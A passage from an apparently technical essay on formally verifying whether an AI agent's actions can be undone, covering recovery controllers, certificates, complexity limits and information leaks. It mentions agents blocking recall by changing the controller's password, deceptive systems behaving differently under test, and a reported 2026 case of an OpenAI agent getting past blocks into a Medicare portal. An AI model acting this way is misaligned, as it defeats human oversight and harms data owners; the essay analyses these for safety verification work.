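A separate recovery controller removes this dependence. It is a fixed program, with its own access to the backup, that takes over when the operator recalls the agent. It follows one known return policy $\pi_r$, so the verifier no longer has to ask whether a suitable policy exists. It computes how well this one works:

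$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi_r(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The probability of return from C is 0.98 if the controller restores the documents at once, but only 0.941 if it first sends confirmation messages for four steps. In the second case, C loses its mark and the agent may no longer archive anything.

The controller can be much simpler than the agent. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about backup policies that take over when a safety constraint is at risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup system has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. A proof that the backup system can stop the car safely may still hold when the proof about ordinary driving no longer applies.

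The agent could still prevent the return by revoking the controller's access, for example by changing a password. The world model therefore needs another state in which the backup exists but the controller can't use it. The return probability from that state is 0, so changing the password counts as leaving the marked states. If the model doesn't include passwords, the verifier will pass an agent that changes them.

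### When to stop calculating

In larger models the values may keep changing slightly for thousands of rounds, so the verifier needs a rule for when to stop. Most tools used to stop once another round changed the values by less than a small threshold. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result can then be arbitrarily far from the true probability.

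For example, suppose a tool stops when the change is below 0.001. In the slow backup system from earlier, each attempt to restore succeeds with probability 0.001 and a failed attempt does no harm. The tool stops after two rounds with a return probability of about 0.002, although the true value is 1. This error is at least cautious, but the same rule is dangerous when the tool calculates the probability of *leaving* the marked states. If an unattended backup fails with probability 0.0005 per step, the tool stops after one round at 0.0005, although an agent that waits forever leaves with probability 1.

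*Interval iteration* avoids this by updating two values for each state, a lower bound that starts at 0 and an upper bound that starts at 1. It stops when they are close enough together. For C in the archive example, the bounds are 0.98 and 0.99 after one round, 0.98 and 0.9801 after two, and both 0.98 after three. (The verifier first sets the bounds for X to 0, because a search of the model finds no path from X to H.)

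The upper bound can stay too high if the agent can remain somewhere forever without risk. If the backup never decayed, waiting in C would always lead back to C, and the upper bound for C would stay at 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the upper bound is often useless in such models. The standard solution, which Hartmanns includes in his algorithm, is to merge any group of states that the agent can move among forever. In this example, merging removes the option of waiting, and the upper bound falls to 0.98.

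The verifier should mark a state only if the state's whole interval meets the threshold. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the answer is unknown until further rounds narrow the interval. A verifier of recoverability can safely leave such states unmarked, since a smaller marked set can only raise the calculated probability of leaving the set. Hartmanns observed in 2021 that none of three leading tools (PRISM, Storm and mcsta) appeared to check whether the threshold lies inside the interval.

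Rounding can also change the result. Hartmanns tested the three tools on a small model in which the true probability exceeds one half by $10^{-18}$. In at least some settings, each tool wrongly reported that the probability was at most one half. His solution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Kohlen and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify interval iteration with this kind of rounding, down to the low-level code. The verified program was competitive in speed with existing tools.

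### Certificates and proof of progress

Developers can have a program produce a certificate with each result, and have a much simpler program check the certificate, instead of proving that the whole program is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people then need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the AI system, and the checker can be a few hundred lines of code.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates of this kind, which consist of a claimed probability for each state and, where necessary, further evidence. The checker compares each state's claim with the average of the claims for the states one step later.

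This comparison is enough to verify an upper bound. Suppose that the agent, having archived the documents, restores them at once and then leaves them alone. A certificate might give upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching X of 0 from H, 0.02 from C and 1 from X. One step after C, the average bound is $0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$, which doesn't exceed the bound for C. The other two states also pass, so the bounds hold.

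The same comparison doesn't prove a lower bound. Suppose again that the backup never decays, and that someone claims a return probability of 1 from C. If the agent waits, it is still in C one step later, so the inequality holds only because it compares the claim with itself. But the agent never gets home by waiting, and the true return probability is 0.98.

A lower bound therefore also needs a proof of progress. Chatterjee and colleagues add a number $r(s)$ for each state, which bounds the number of steps on some path to an acceptable state. The path may use only actions that support the claimed probability. Restoring the documents doesn't support a claim of 1, because it reaches H with probability 0.98. Only waiting supports that claim, and waiting gets no closer to H, so C has no finite $r$ and the checker rejects the claim. A claim of 0.98 passes because restoring supports it and can reach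 H in one step.

| State | Claimed return probability | Steps to go, $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.98 | 1 |
| X | 0 | infinite |

This is a complete certificate for the return probabilities in the archive example. The checker requires a finite $r$ only where the claimed probability is above 0.

The researchers built the method into Storm, where certificates helped them find bugs in their own code. With an exact algorithm, producing a certificate typically took at most twice as long as producing an uncertified result. They also wrote a checker and proved it correct with a proof assistant. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. But they have not verified the step that translates a written description into an MDP, so every certificate would still pass if that step turned a 2% risk into 0.2%.

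### Continuous worlds

A robot's position or a car's speed can take infinitely many values, so a checker can't go through the states one by one. A certificate for such a system is a function that must satisfy certain conditions at every state in a region.

Žikelić and colleagues use a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a function $V$ that is never negative and tends to fall as the system moves towards its target. To prove that the system reaches the target with probability at least $p$ and avoids a set of unsafe states on the way, the function has to meet these conditions:

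- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $V$ one step later is lower by at least some fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

A gambler who starts with £1, plays only unfavourable games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having £20. For $p = 0.95$, an unsafe state has a value of at least 20, so by the same reasoning the system reaches one with probability at most 0.05. The fixed decrease proves progress, because without it the system could avoid the unsafe states forever and never reach the target.

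The method also works for the archive. Let C be the starting state, H the target and X the unsafe state, with $V(H) = 0$, $V(C) = 1$ and $V(X) = 25$. If the controller restores the documents at once, the expected value after one step is $0.02 \times 25 = 0.5$, which is lower than 1, so the return probability is at least 0.95. If it waits, the expected value rises to $0.99 + 0.25 = 1.24$, so we can't use V to prove that bound.

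In a continuous world, finding a suitable function is the hard part. Žikelić and colleagues represent it as a neural network and can train the controller along with it. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual procedure as guided by counterexamples, which are states where a candidate function breaks a condition. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains the controller and certificate together, because developers otherwise have to retrain a failing controller repeatedly without clear guidance on how to improve it. For systems that change continuously in time, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also covers the requirement that the system stay in the target region after reaching it.

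Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use polynomials instead of neural networks. If a polynomial is a sum of squares, it can't be negative anywhere, so an optimisation program can establish infinitely many inequalities at once. Their function also depends on the number of steps left, which suits a return with a deadline. It may violate the exact conditions slightly, provided that the final bound subtracts the violations:

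$$P(\text{success within } H \text{ steps}) \ge \gamma - \Big(\alpha_H + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \beta_i\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is the function's lowest value over the starting states, and $\alpha_H$ and $\beta_i$ measure the violations. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, $\alpha_H$ is 0.005 and $\beta_i$ is 0.001 for each of ten steps, the proven probability is 0.965.

### Checking by simulation

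If no proof is feasible, a verifier can run the recovery controller many times in the world model and count the successes. Suppose the controller succeeds in 9,800 of 10,000 runs from C. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, the controller's return probability is at least 0.961 with 99.9% confidence. That meets the threshold of 0.95, with a small chance that the sample was misleading.

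The chance of wrongly marking at least one state grows with the number of checks. If a verifier tests 1,000 states at 99.9% confidence each, it may wrongly mark one of them on average. For a fixed list of states, the verifier can correct for this by raising the confidence per state. At 99.9999% per state, the bound for C falls only to 0.954, and the verifier can be 99.9% confident in all 1,000 results together. But if an agent runs indefinitely and keeps reaching new states, the errors continue to add up. Žikelić and colleagues consider statistical methods with this weakness unsuitable for long or infinite horizons.

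Simulation is also better for checking a fixed controller than for checking the agent. An agent that deletes everything in one run out of a million has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 simulations without doing so. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a deceptive system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave differently when it sees them. No number of runs with one agent can establish what the worst possible agent would do.

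### When the world model is wrong

The results of all these methods hold for the world model, whose probabilities are usually estimates. A more careful verifier uses a set of possible models and requires the agent to pass in each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour in particular, because a model that lists what people might do is easier to get right than one that predicts what they will do. Suppose the recovery controller needs a manager's approval, which is known only to take at most three steps. The worst-case probability of recovery is $0.98 \times 0.99^3 \approx 0.951$, so C keeps its mark.

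When each transition probability is known only to lie within a range, the verifier can assume the least favourable value at every step:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_k(s')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probabilities considered possible for action $a$ in state $s$. If restoring the documents succeeds with a probability between 0.96 and 0.99, the verifier uses 0.96 and marks C. If the range starts at 0.94, C is unmarked and archiving counts as leaving the marked states with certainty. A small change in an estimate can therefore reverse the verdict on an action.

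Separate ranges can also be too pessimistic, because they ignore connections between events. Suppose documents are backed up at two sites and a fire has destroyed one backup, but nobody knows which. A controller that tries both sites will certainly recover the documents. If the model gives each backup its own range from 0 to 1 for the probability that it survived, the worst case is that both are gone, and the return probability is 0. A list of two complete models, one for each possible fire, gives the correct return probability of 1. As in the definition by Moldovan and Abbeel, one return policy must work in both models.

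Some errors lie outside every model in the set. For these, the verifier can fall back on Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound of $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.001 per step and a horizon of 1,000 steps, it is only

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

To keep this figure at 0.95, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000 steps. Errors affect the return much less because it is short. At an error rate of 0.001, restoring the documents in one step still works with probability at least $0.98 \times 0.999 \approx 0.979$. The errors mainly weaken the guarantee that the agent stays in the marked states over a long horizon.

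This is a reason to watch for model errors while the agent works. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example includes monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and start the backup system if they don't. An error then causes a permanent loss only if the monitor misses it or the recovery controller fails too. When a system changes, its certificates may need to change as well, and *VeRecycle* studies how to reuse the parts that remain valid.

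A monitor helps only if it detects the error while recovery is still possible. If the restore command has stopped working, an agent that has already archived the documents will find out too late. Regular test restores from a spare copy would reveal the fault while the documents are still in the folder.

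## Which versions of the check are tractable, and which are impossible?

The archive example takes only a few lines of arithmetic because its model has three states. On larger models, the same check can take anywhere from a few seconds to longer than anyone could wait. For some kinds of model, the check is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

### Models that list every state

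The check is tractable if the world model is a finite MDP that lists every state and transition. Linear programming finds the highest return probability from every state in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The same method gives the highest probability that any agent leaves the marked states.

The memory and time needed depend heavily on which version of recoverability the verifier checks. For a model with a million states, checking return to one target takes one number per state, or about 8 MB of memory. A set of acceptable states needs no more memory, because it counts as a single target. Attainable utility preservation with 30 goals needs 30 million numbers. Relative reachability needs one for every pair of states, which is a trillion numbers, or 8 TB. If one target takes a minute to calculate, all million take almost two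 years. The calculation still runs in polynomial time, since the number of pairs is the square of the number of states, but it would be too slow for most developers.

The verifier can save most of this work by sampling targets. Suppose it picks 10,000 targets at random and averages their losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average loss exceeds the sample average by more than 0.019 with probability at most 0.001. For the same confidence about all million states the agent might get into at once, the margin grows to 0.032. The wider margin holds even if the agent knows which targets are in the sample, because it covers every state the agent could choose.

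But sampling can support a limit only on the average loss, not on the loss to the worst-hit option. If an action makes 100 of the million states unreachable, the sample contains none of them with probability 0.37, and even if it contains one, the average loss barely changes. If people care about particular states, the verifier has to check those every time.

### Models described by variables

Engineers usually describe a real system with variables rather than listing its states, and each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Twenty such variables give about a million states, and 60 give about $10^{18}$. At eight bytes per state, the table of return probabilities for 60 variables would take up about nine million terabytes.

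The verifier can sometimes avoid this growth by splitting the model. If 60 documents each have their own backup and nothing connects them, the verifier can check the three-state archive once and multiply the results. If all 60 backups are on one server, they can fail together, so the verifier has to include the server in the model.

In general there is no such shortcut. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites Bylander's proof that planning in STRIPS is *PSPACE-complete*. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a way back to a given state is a planning problem of this kind.

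Checking reversibility can be even harder when outcomes are uncertain. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weak versions of reversibility, which require only some chance of return from each outcome, are also PSPACE-complete. The strong versions, which require that the agent eventually succeed, are EXPTIME-hard, so any algorithm for them needs exponential time on some inputs. For action templates that apply to any number of objects, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some tasks are undecidable because they depend on undecidable questions in first-order logic.

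These results describe the worst case, and many models are far easier. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) describes a class of problems in which every variable is reversible. If each action changes only one variable, the running time is proportional to at most

$$D\,|A|\,(D^2 + |V|)$$

where $D$ is the largest number of values a variable can take, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|V|$ is the number of variables. The class includes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 60 discs and six possible moves per disc, the formula gives about 75,000.

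The solution itself takes $2^{60}-1$ moves, or about 36,500 years at a million moves per second. The algorithm can write it down only because it uses macros, which are named sequences of actions that other sequences can reuse. A verifier could therefore quickly prove that a way back exists even though it would take too long to carry out. This is another reason for a specification to include a deadline.

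### When the recovery controller can't see the whole state

All of this assumes that whoever carries out the return can see the current state. In a *partially observable* MDP, they see only signals that depend on it. Suppose the recovery controller can't see whether the backup still exists. After $k$ steps of waiting, it should assign probability $0.99^k$ to the backup having survived. This probability differs for every $k$, so even the three-state archive leads to infinitely many beliefs, and the best action can depend on which one the controller holds.

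Without a deadline, it is undecidable whether some return policy succeeds with at least a given probability. This follows from results on probabilistic automata that date from the 1970s. A deadline leaves only finitely many policies to compare, which makes the question decidable, but the comparison can still take exponential time. (Moldovan and Abbeel's NP-hardness result has a similar cause, because their agent can't see which of the possible models it is in.)

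The verifier can avoid this search by checking one fixed recovery controller with limited memory. The check then takes polynomial time again. For example, a model with a million states and a controller with ten memory states have ten million combinations. For the period before the recall, the verifier can assume that the agent sees everything. This may overstate the agent's knowledge, but the resulting bound on the risk is still valid.

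### Models with infinitely many states

In a Petri net, the number of tokens in a place may have no upper limit. If tokens stand for copies of a document and an agent can always make another copy, the model has infinitely many states, so the verifier can't check them one by one.

Some questions about whether a system can return to a state are still decidable. Best and Esparza, in *Existence of home states in Petri nets is decidable*, give an algorithm that finds a home state whenever a Petri net has one. They also prove that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a Petri net can reach a given state.

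*On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022) studies a version closer to a safety specification, in which the system must be able to get from every reachable state into an agreed set. Jančar and Leroux check this by looking for a *core* among the states that have no path into the agreed set. Every other state with no such path can lead to the core, so the property fails exactly when the system can reach the core. In the archive example, the core is X, which the agent can reach from H. They prove that an algorithm can solve the problem for any Petri net if the agreed set can be described in simple linear arithmetic.

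However, the problem is *Ackermann-complete*, which means the running time can grow as fast as the Ackermann function. In one common version of this function, the value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. No algorithm with a running time bounded by a fixed tower of exponentials can solve every case.

A small change to the specification makes the problem undecidable. Suppose a company replaces a system and requires that the new one can always return to some state the old one could have produced. Jančar and Leroux show that when both systems are modeled as Petri nets, no algorithm can decide in general whether the new system meets this requirement.

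A way home also guarantees less in an infinite model. In a finite MDP where every reachable state has a way home, some policy returns with probability 1. Suppose instead that the number of stray copies has no limit, that it rises by one with probability 2/3 at each step and falls by one with probability 1/3, and that home means having none. There is always a path home, but starting from one stray copy, the probability of ever getting there is 1/2. Limiting the number of copies removes both difficulties because it makes the model finite. With at most 1,000 copies in each of three places, the model has about a billion states.

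### Continuous motion

A *hybrid automaton* combines continuous change with discrete switches, such as a room's temperature and a heater turning on and off. In 1998, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues identified a boundary between hybrid automata for which reachability is decidable and those for which it is not. They gave an exact algorithm, which needs only polynomial memory, for models where each continuous variable changes independently at a rate within set limits and is reset whenever a switch changes those limits. Reachability is also decidable for a model with ordinary clocks, but adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable.

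Engineers therefore often settle for approximate answers. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats the return as a game in which a controller steers towards the acceptable states while a disturbance pushes against it. A computer divides the state space into a grid and calculates which points the controller can win from. The same kind of calculation gives the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the system within its limits forever. A specification needs this set if the system must stay safe after it returns.

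The grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. In practice, grid methods have been limited to about five or six dimensions, while a standard model of a quadcopter has 12, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Neural networks can approximate the result in more dimensions, but a verifier needs a separate certificate before it can rely on their estimates.

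| Model | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| finite MDP, every state listed | highest probability of return | polynomial time |
| finite MDP, every state listed | relative reachability for all pairs | polynomial time, but a trillion values for a million states |
| STRIPS, outcomes certain | is there a way back to a given state? | PSPACE-complete |
| variables, outcomes uncertain | weak reversibility | PSPACE-complete |
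| variables, outcomes uncertain | strong reversibility | EXPTIME-hard |
| partially observable MDP, no deadline | can any policy return with a given probability? | undecidable |
| partially observable MDP, fixed controller with limited memory | probability that this controller returns | polynomial time |
| Petri net | can every reachable state lead into an agreed set? | decidable, Ackermann-complete |
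| Petri net | the same, if the set is whatever another net can reach | undecidable |
| hybrid automaton | can the system reach a given state? | undecidable in general, polynomial memory for a restricted class |

### How a simplified model can invent a way home

If a model is too large to check, the verifier can check a simplified version of it, called an abstraction. In verification, the abstraction usually allows everything the real model can do, and possibly more. If harm is unreachable in the abstraction, it is also unreachable in the real model. This reasoning fails for recoverability, because the added behaviour may include a path to recovery that the real model lacks.

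The following variant of the archive has three states. The recovery controller needs a key to restore the documents, and the key can expire.

| State | If the controller restores | What else can happen |
|---|---|---|
| H (documents in place) | H | nothing |
| K (backup exists, key works) | H | the key expires, leading to L |
| L (backup exists, key expired) | L | nothing |

Suppose the verifier merges K and L into one state, B, because the backup exists in both. In the simplified model, restoring from B can lead either to H or back to B. If the verifier checks only whether a path exists from B to H, it marks B as recoverable, even though no path leads from L to H.

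The controller can't distinguish K from L, and in L it will fail however often it tries, so it is a mistake to treat the two outcomes as if the controller could choose between them. If the verifier assumes the worse outcome every time, it leaves B unmarked. This is correct for L but too cautious for K, and splitting B again can remove the false alarm.

Researchers call the general condition *alternating simulation*. For every group of merged states, it requires the following:

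- The simplified model gives the controller an action only if a matching action exists in every state of the group.
- The outcomes of that action in the simplified model cover everything that the matching actions could lead to.
- Any move that the agent or the environment can make in one state of the group is also possible in the simplified model.

The verifier has to underestimate what the recovery controller can do and overestimate what everyone else can do, so that any return the controller can guarantee in the simplified model is also guaranteed in the real one. The same applies to probabilities. If restoring succeeds with probability 0.98 in one state and 0.96 in another, and the controller would otherwise lose the documents, the merged state gets 0.96.

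*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* uses both kinds of simplification to check whether an agent can undo an action within a budget. In its example, a shopping agent places an order. If the item hasn't shipped, getting it back into the cart costs 3 units, one each to cancel, search again and add the item. If it has shipped, the agent must return it for 10 units instead of cancelling, so the total is 12.

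Suppose a relaxed model merges shipped and unshipped orders and assumes the lower-cost route. It gives a minimum cost of 3, which is enough to reject a budget of 2. It can't show whether a budget of 5 is enough, because the merged model has a way back within that budget even though a shipped order has none.

To prove that an action *can* be undone, the paper's method searches a model that contains only the variables in the action's precondition, provided that the action changes no others. The test by Chrpa and colleagues uses the same restriction. The full model may contain a more efficient undo plan.

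The researchers tested 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. Using the restricted model, they proved that 900 of them had some way back from every outcome. For 383 of these, they also found a limit on the cost of a guaranteed return. For another 506, they found a return that would eventually succeed but might need any number of attempts, so its cost had no upper limit. Other tests proved 158 actions irreversible, leaving 813 (43%) unclassified. The planners never ran out of time, so faster computers alone wouldn't have closed this gap. The gap remained because each test can prove only one kind of answer, and 693 actions didn't meet the condition for the restricted model.

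### Arbitrary agents

Besides the world model, the agent itself can make verification difficult if the verifier has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. Nayebi examines this case because an attacker could overwrite an agent's values, and the verifier would then have to check whatever program resulted. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating his conditions for staying under human control.

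The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. The same argument applies to the archive, because for any program, one can build an agent that leaves the documents alone while it runs the program and deletes them all if the program finishes. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent will destroy the documents could also tell whether any program finishes, so no such verifier can exist.

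Nayebi extends the result to verifiers that can use the records of oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The theorem assumes that the agent can be any program with unlimited time and memory, and that the verifier must be right in every case.

Nayebi then considers a verifier that checks only a fixed number of steps. It runs the agent repeatedly in a simulated environment and records whether a violation occurs, adding random noise to each answer to protect private data. He claims that this procedure decides in randomised polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly 0. This requires that the verifier can simulate the environment and recognise a violation, and that the number of steps is not too large.

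As stated, the claim is too strong. The procedure declares the agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so with enough runs, an agent that misbehaves in 10% of them will almost certainly pass. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because no number of runs can distinguish a probability of 0 from a very small one. Suppose an agent picks 40 true-or-false values at random and deletes the documents exactly when the values satisfy a certain logical formula. If only one combination does, the probability of deletion is about $10^{-12}$. A fast, reliable test for a probability of exactly 0 would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem.

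A weaker version of the result does hold. If an agent completes three million independent simulations without a violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below one in a million. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the rate the verifier wants to rule out. This bound applies only to the simulated environment and the chosen number of steps.

The limit on the number of steps matters less for recoverability than for many other properties. A proof that an agent does no harm for 1,000 steps does not cover step 1,001. But if the verifier has proved that the agent is still in a marked state after 1,000 steps, the operator can recall it then, and the recovery controller has a known chance of getting it home. The operator can also run the check again and let the agent continue, although the risks of successive periods add up.

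### Systems designed to be checked

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, comes close to concluding that nobody can verify advanced AI systems. He accepts that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though the check may be intractable. But he argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to its own code. In his view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate automatically.

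Undecidability rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every possible program, but not one that approves only what it can prove safe and rejects everything else. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly, and programmers learn to write code that passes. The drawback of such a verifier is that it rejects some safe systems.

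Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents as one way around his theorem, but thinks people are unlikely to do this. For recoverability, people can restrict the agent's actions instead of its code. Suppose a filter blocks deletion by the earlier agent, which would delete everything if a certain program finished. The verifier then doesn't need to know whether the program finishes, because the bound for the worst policy behind the filter also applies to this agent. The proof holds only if the agent can't modify the filter or act through a channel that the model leaves out.

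Developers can treat self-modification in the same way. A new version of the system runs only after it has passed the check, and if the verifier finds no proof, the old version keeps running. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices because each gives up some of the system's generality, a limit on verification time, or the exactness of the guarantee. How much the sacrifice matters depends on the system's purpose. A program that manages a folder of documents loses little if it can perform only a dozen approved actions, but a list of approved actions could rule out much of the work people want from a system built for open-ended research.

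## Can disclosed information or a changed belief be undone?

A list of approved actions for the archive system would probably include opening a document and sending a message. Neither action moves the documents, so in the three-state model both lead from H (documents in place) back to H, with a return probability of 1. If the agent mistakenly emails the documents to an outside contractor, the folder and the backup remain intact, but the model does not record that the contractor has read everything. Published classifications of agents' actions can have the same gap. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats reading a file as an action that leaves the world unchanged and never needs undoing.

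### Adding readers to the model

We can make the leak visible by recording in each state whether the contractor has read the documents, which gives the model six states. Sending the documents leads from "in place, unread" to "in place, read", and no action leads back, because the agent can't make the contractor forget. The return probability therefore falls from 1 to 0. Under relative reachability without discounting, the leak makes three of the six states unreachable, while deleting unread documents makes five unreachable.

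But the same change makes nearly every useful message irreversible. Suppose the model also records whether the owner knows that her documents are in the archive. Once the agent tells her, no action can return her to not knowing. A rule that requires a 95% chance of getting back to the exact earlier state therefore forbids this report as well as the leak. Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem, because if the agent always reports a failed backup, she can infer from its silence that the backup is fine.

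A strict rule against irreversible actions therefore forbids speech, and people can't easily correct a system that isn't allowed to tell them what it has done. As with clocks and logs, designers have to declare which differences matter, in this case by specifying whose knowledge counts and on which subjects.

### Noninterference

Computer security has a standard definition of leaking nothing, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982 under the name *noninterference*. In a version for systems with random outcomes, an observer learns nothing about a secret if every sequence of observations $o$ is equally likely whatever the secret is:

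$$P(o \mid x) = P(o \mid x') \quad \text{for all secrets } x, x'$$

If the secret is what the documents contain, an agent that sends the contractor the words "archiving complete" after every job satisfies this condition. It would violate the condition if it added the size of the archive, because longer documents would produce a different message. The contractor also observes when a message arrives, so an agent that takes longer over longer documents leaks information about their length.

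The definition compares runs with different secrets, so a log of one run isn't enough to establish that a system satisfies it. A verifier can check this by exploring two copies of the world model side by side, with different secrets but the same public inputs. As with relative reachability, the work grows with the number of pairs of states, so checking a large model takes a lot of computation.

Noninterference is also too strict for many ordinary systems. When a login page rejects a password, it reveals that the correct password is something else. Noninterference would forbid even this, and we want to allow login pages, so we need a way to measure how much a message reveals.

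### Measuring a leak

*Quantitative information flow* is the study of such measures. One of them, which Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009, is the probability that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before any message, the best guess is the most likely secret, so the probability is

$$V = \max_x p(x)$$

After a message $o$, the observer picks the most likely secret given that message. Averaged over all the messages the observer might receive, the probability of a correct guess is

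$$V' = \sum_o p(o)\, \max_x p(x \mid o)$$

An outsider who knows that a password is one of 20 equally likely words has a 0.05 chance of guessing it in one try. If the agent reveals which of four groups of five words contains the password, the chance rises to 0.20. With three tries, the chance rises from 0.15 to 0.60.

No later message can lower the average chance of an *ideal observer*, who draws every conclusion the evidence supports and never forgets. The reason is that such an observer can always ignore a message and keep the old guess. A particular message can still lower the chance. Suppose the observer thinks one word has a probability of 0.6 and each of four others 0.1, and then learns whether the password is the first word. If it isn't, the chance of a correct guess drops to 0.25. But the observer is certain of the password in the other 60% of cases, so the average rises from 0.6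 to

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$$

A real observer is easier to mislead than an ideal one. If the agent falsely tells the outsider that the password is among the other 15 words, and the outsider believes it, the chance of a correct guess falls to 0. A specification would therefore reward the agent for lying after a leak if it were based on how well real people guess, but not if it were based on an ideal observer who allows for the possibility of lies.

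A complete leak can also barely change the average if it is rare. An agent that reveals the password in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest raises the average chance of guessing it only from 0.05 to about 0.06. If that 1% matters, the specification has to limit either the chance of a correct guess after each possible message or the probability of a message that reveals too much.

### Changing the password

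The owner can respond to the leak by choosing a new password at random from the 20 words, which lowers the outsider's chance of getting in back to 0.05. This restores the security that the secrecy was meant to provide. The disclosure itself has not been undone, because the outsider still knows which five words the old password was among.

After a password leaks, the acceptable states can be defined as those in which no outsider has more than a 0.05 probability of getting in per try. A return policy of changing the password reaches such a state with certainty. No policy can reach a state in which no outsider knows anything about the old password. The limit on access is therefore the better specification, provided that it covers everything the old password protected. Changing the password once isn't enough if the owner also uses it for her email, or if it reveals a habit she follows when picking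 new ones.

The outsider's chance of getting in first also depends on how long the owner takes to react. If the outsider can try one word an hour, that chance is 0.60 when the owner needs three hours and 1 when the owner needs five.

Many secrets can't be replaced the way a password can. A patient can't replace a diagnosis, and a company has to give something up to change its plans. Once such information is disclosed, people can at most delete copies, limit how others use it and pay compensation.

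### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia combined these cases. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way around blocks that had kept it from certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

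Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. In a model that records only what is on the server, the incident's only effect is therefore one small file, which an administrator can delete.

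The rest of the damage is what the agent read. Some of that information can be made useless to others, just as a leaked password can be changed. File names and settings would help another intruder only while the old portal is in use, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform, which would make much of that knowledge worthless. The non-public statistics can't be replaced this way. They were aggregate figures, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, but he was judging how sensitive the information was, not whether its disclosure could be undone.

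Unlike with a human reader, an operator can delete what an AI agent has read from its working context. Zhai and colleagues count this layer of an agent's state as always reversible. Deleting it doesn't remove the information from logs or from a model trained on the run, so a verifier would have to include those copies in the world model.

Finding no evidence of access does not show that nobody accessed the information. Disclosure is hard to rule out because a file looks the same after someone has read it, whereas a deleted file is visibly missing. The Australian government's systems had not detected the breach of its health portal, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would examine why.

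A recoverability specification has to count the time until the owner finds out towards the deadline, because the owner has no reason to start recovering before then. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government announced in November that it would set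 up an AI safety regulator.

### Effects on what people believe

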